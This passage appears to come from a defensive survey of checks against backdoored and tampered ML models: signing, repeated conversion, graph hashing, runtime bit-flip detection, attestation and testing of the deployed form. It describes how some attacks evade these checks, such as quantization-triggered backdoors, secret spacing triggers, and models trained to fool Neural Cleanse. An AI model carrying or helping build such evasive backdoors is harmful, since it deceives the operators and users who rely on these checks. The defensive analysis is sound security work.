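The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released a tool for signing models in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). A standard format followed in June. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that one signature covers every file in a release, including the weights, settings and tokenizer. HiddenLayer, which helped write the standard, says that two large model collections, NVIDIA's NGC catalogue and Google's Kaggle, are adopting it. These announcements don't show how many published models are signed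 or how many users check the signatures.

A signature has to cover the whole release. *BadEngram* (2026) describes a backdoor in language models that look up some information in a separate memory table. The attack leaves the table unchanged and alters six blocks of weights that connect the table to the rest of the model, so a check of the table alone would miss the attack. A verifier that hashed every file rejected the altered model and identified all six blocks.

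The same paper acknowledges that its verifier can't detect a model that was malicious before its publisher signed it. Suppose the attacker who prepared StarCoder-3b to write insecure code had signed the full-precision file. The signature would pass verification because the file hadn't changed since it was signed, but a user who then quantized the model with honest software would get one that usually writes insecure code.

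A publisher's signature also can't verify a converted model file, because conversion changes its hashes. Whoever converted the file can sign the new version, but that signature only identifies them and doesn't show that they converted the model honestly.

### Repeating the conversion

A user can check whether a model was tampered with during conversion by repeating the conversion from the publisher's signed weights with trusted software and comparing the results. Any difference in the rounded weights, the graph or the chat template would need an explanation. This comparison would expose the rounding attack QuRA.

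The comparison works only if the user knows the software version, the settings and any sample texts that the converter used. Liu and Tsai found no popular repository that recorded all the relevant details. The OpenSSF group plans to add more information to signed records, such as the model version and the hardware used. Another industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), approved a paper on such records, *Signing ML Artifacts*, in September 2025.

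Repeating the conversion and comparing the files can't expose a quantization-conditioned backdoor, because an honest conversion produces the same malicious model each time. The comparison also fails if both conversions use the same compromised tool. A second, independently obtained compiler might reveal a malicious compiler like the one in ImpNet, but honest compilers also produce different code from the same model, so someone would have to work out which differences matter.

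### Comparing the graph with a trusted copy

Weight checksums miss backdoors in the computational graph. Schulz and colleagues therefore recommend hashing or signing the complete graph, and suggest a public registry of hashes for trusted releases. Graph scanners struggle to recognise an added branch as malicious, but a user could detect the change by comparing hashes. However, legitimate converters also change the graph and its hash, so the registry would need an entry for each approved version.

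*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) had earlier proposed a trusted graph to detect tampering during training. In the attack it addresses, someone changes the code that calculates the training error, which adds operations to the graph used in training. An expert checks and signs a correct graph beforehand, and the software compares the actual graph with it at every training step. This check would not detect a change made to the finished model. Applying the idea to deployed graphs is straightforward, but it requires a trustworthy original. If the publisher built the backdoor into the first release, the trusted copy contains it too.

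### Checks while the model runs

To catch bit flips, an operator has to check the copy in memory. Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021), in *RADAR*, check 8-bit weights as the processor fetches them, which leaves an attacker almost no time between check and use. The method divides the weights into groups, adds up each group to get a sum M, and keeps two bits:

first bit = floor(M / 256) mod 2

second bit = floor(M / 128) mod 2

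Suppose M is 300, which gives the check bits 1 and 0. If a flip in the top bit turns a weight of 5 into −123, M falls to 172 and the check bits become 0 and 1, so the check raises an alarm. If a flip in the lowest bit turns the 5 into 4, M falls to 299 and the check bits stay the same, so the check misses the flip. A secret key determines which weights count as negative in the sum, to stop an attacker from choosing flips that cancel out.

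Ten chosen bit flips cut the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on ImageNet from 69.8% to 0.18%. The RADAR check detected more than nine of the ten on average, and setting every affected group of 512 weights to zero brought accuracy back to 60.7%. In a simulated processor, the check added about 1.8% to the running time.

These results are for an attack that tries to destroy accuracy and therefore nearly always flips the top bit. Tol and colleagues point out that a backdoor attack could avoid that bit. Flipping the next bit changes M by 64, which would alter the two stored bits only about half the time. Li, Rakin and colleagues propose storing a third bit to cover this case. They also argue that an attacker who avoids the top bit needs about 30 flips instead of 10, but that figure is for destroying accuracy and may not hold for a backdoor.

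More thorough checks can be slow and use a lot of space. Tol and colleagues estimate that an older method called weight encoding would need 834 seconds and 375 megabytes to protect every layer of a ResNet-34, whose 8-bit weights take up about 22 megabytes.

For language models, *SilentStriker* (2025) says that scanning billions of weights takes too much computation to be practical, and that defenders have turned to watching for nonsensical output instead. Its attack evades this check by keeping the model's wrong answers fluent. In *LM-Fix*, Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues (2025) describe a check that needs much less computation than a full scan. They run a fixed text of about 200 tokens through the model and compare the numbers from the last layer with a stored copy. This detected more than 94% of single bit flips and nearly all multiple flips, and added roughly 1% to 8% to the running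 time. They measured this on a data-centre processor, so the added time could still be a problem on the small devices that *SilentStriker* considers.

LM-Fix can run after every request, before the user sees the answer. Tahmasivand and colleagues say that less frequent checks are also safe because Rowhammer is slow, taking about 30 hours per memory bank on a graphics card. That seems too optimistic, because an attacker can find the weak cells in advance, and GPUThor has since made flips on some graphics cards far more common.

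*SANAI* (2026) detects and corrects bit flips. It hides check data inside the weights, much as ECC memory stores extra bits beside the data. In one set of targeted attacks, this protection cut the success rate to nearly zero in almost every case, but a few attacks still succeeded.

All these methods compare the running weights with a reference recorded earlier, so they miss any backdoor the model already had at that point. Flips outside the weights need other checks. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) proposes hashing each block of cached text when the software stores it, then checking the hash whenever another request reuses the block. If the hashes differ, the software discards the block and recalculates it. This check could still miss a flip that affects a single request before the block is reused.

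**Hardware attestation** gives a remote user evidence of what a server loaded. A protected part of the machine hashes the software as it starts and signs the result with a key stored in the hardware. If the record also covers the model and the program that runs it, the user can detect a substituted file. Like an ordinary signature, attestation can't show that an approved model is harmless. A record made at start-up also can't reveal later bit flips.

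*TensorCommitments* (2026) tries to verify the computation behind each answer. It considers a server that alters the weights, internal signals or prompt. One simulated attacker overwrites the model's highest output scores with those from a clean run, which would fool a verifier that compared only those scores.

### Testing the deployed form

Only behaviour checks can expose a model prepared by its own publisher, and they have to run on the model in the form people will use. Tian et al. and Dardini et al. both recommend testing that form. Doing so would catch most of the language-model attacks that need no trigger beyond quantization or pruning.

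A tester who doesn't know what to look for can give the same prompts to the full-precision and quantized models and compare the answers. Dardini and colleagues suggest this, along with trying several quantization methods and investigating any that produce a model that behaves differently. Since ordinary quantization also changes some answers, the tester has to look for a pattern, such as a brand name that appears only after quantization.

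Most tests that compare two models' answers miss a backdoor with a secret input trigger, because both models behave normally unless a test prompt contains the trigger. ImpNet's text trigger, for instance, is one of about 4.8 million possible spacings of the word "and". A tester who tried 10,000 texts, each with a different spacing, would have about a 0.2% chance of hitting the right one.

Backdoor detectors can be run without guessing the trigger, but their results are uneven. Tian and colleagues tested two detectors, MNTD and Neural Cleanse, on CIFAR-10 classifiers after pruning 40% of each model. A score of 1 means the detector perfectly separates backdoored models from clean ones, and 0.5 is guessing. On ResNet-18, MNTD scored 1.00 and Neural Cleanse 0.98. On VGG-16, they scored 0.68 and 0.18, even though the backdoor was active. An attacker can also train a model to evade a known detector.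 Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov did this with an ordinary backdoor, and Neural Cleanse could no longer distinguish their model from a clean one. The backdoor still worked 99.9% of the time, and the model lost 0.9 percentage points of accuracy.

The amount of testing needed depends on who does it. A publisher who wanted to cover twelve quantization formats, three compilers and five chips would have to test up to 180 combinations, and more with every software update. A company that runs one format on one type of server has to test only that combination, then repeat the test when it changes the model, compiler, driver or chip. Automated tests can cover many files, as Patodiya's check of the Ollama library showed.

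No test can rule out changes made after it ends. An attacker who uses OneFlip can wait until the tester has finished and then flip a bit in the running classifier. An operator should therefore convert and compile the model first, test the result, record hashes of exactly what passed, and check the running copy against those hashes. Hashing and testing only the downloaded model would miss changes made during or after conversion.

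### The checks side by side

The table assumes that the defender uses trustworthy tools and has an untampered reference copy where one exists. "Rarely" means that a behaviour test catches the attack only if it includes the secret trigger or uses a detector that happens to work.

| Attack | Publisher's signature | Repeated conversion | Graph comparison | Weight checks during operation | Test of the deployed form |
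|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher's model turns malicious when quantized or pruned, with no input trigger | No | No | No | No | Usually, if the test covers the behaviour |
| Publisher's model needs a secret input as well as quantization, compilation or a certain chip | No | No | No | No | Rarely |
| Converter tampers with the rounding | No, because the file is new | Yes | No | No | Rarely |
| Re-uploader edits the graph | Yes, if the publisher signed that format | Yes | Yes | No | Rarely |
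| Compiler adds a backdoor | No | Perhaps, with a second compiler | No | No | Rarely |
| Attacker flips bits in the weights | No | No | No | Usually | Only if repeated after the flips, and rarely if there is a trigger |
| Attacker flips bits in the program code or cache | No | No | No | Rarely | Only if repeated at the right time |

None of these checks is reliable when the publisher has prepared the model with a secret input trigger. The defender may do better to repair the model without first checking whether it has a backdoor, as some methods for quantized models do.

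### What official guidance recommends

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published advice on AI supply chains with agencies from seven other countries and updated it in March 2026. The agencies recommend hashes and signatures, but warn that these only verify a file against its source and can't detect changes made before publication. They also recommend keeping a register of approved model versions, testing each new version before use, and using repeatable builds, in which users assemble the final model from its components and compare checksums. They further recommend verified boot, which checks a machine's software when the machine starts.

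The agencies don't specify whether a quantized or compiled copy counts as a new version, so an organisation could follow their advice by testing the download and then compressing it, without testing the result. They also list pruning, compression and fine-tuning as ways to disrupt malicious changes hidden in a model, but don't mention that these steps can activate some backdoors while disabling others. It would be safer to treat every compressed or fine-tuned copy as a new version and test it again.

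The US standards agency NIST comes closer to addressing the problem in its December 2025 preliminary draft of the Cyber AI Profile. NIST warns that even small changes to an AI system may introduce unforeseeable risks, and that the only way to learn a change's effects may be to make it and test the result. It also advises organisations to record changes to hardware, software and settings, and to check the integrity of hardware and software before use. In August 2026, NIST's page for the *Workshop Summary Report for “Cyber AI Profile” Hybrid Workshop #1* (Megas, Patrick and Snyder, 2026) still listed the profile as a draft.
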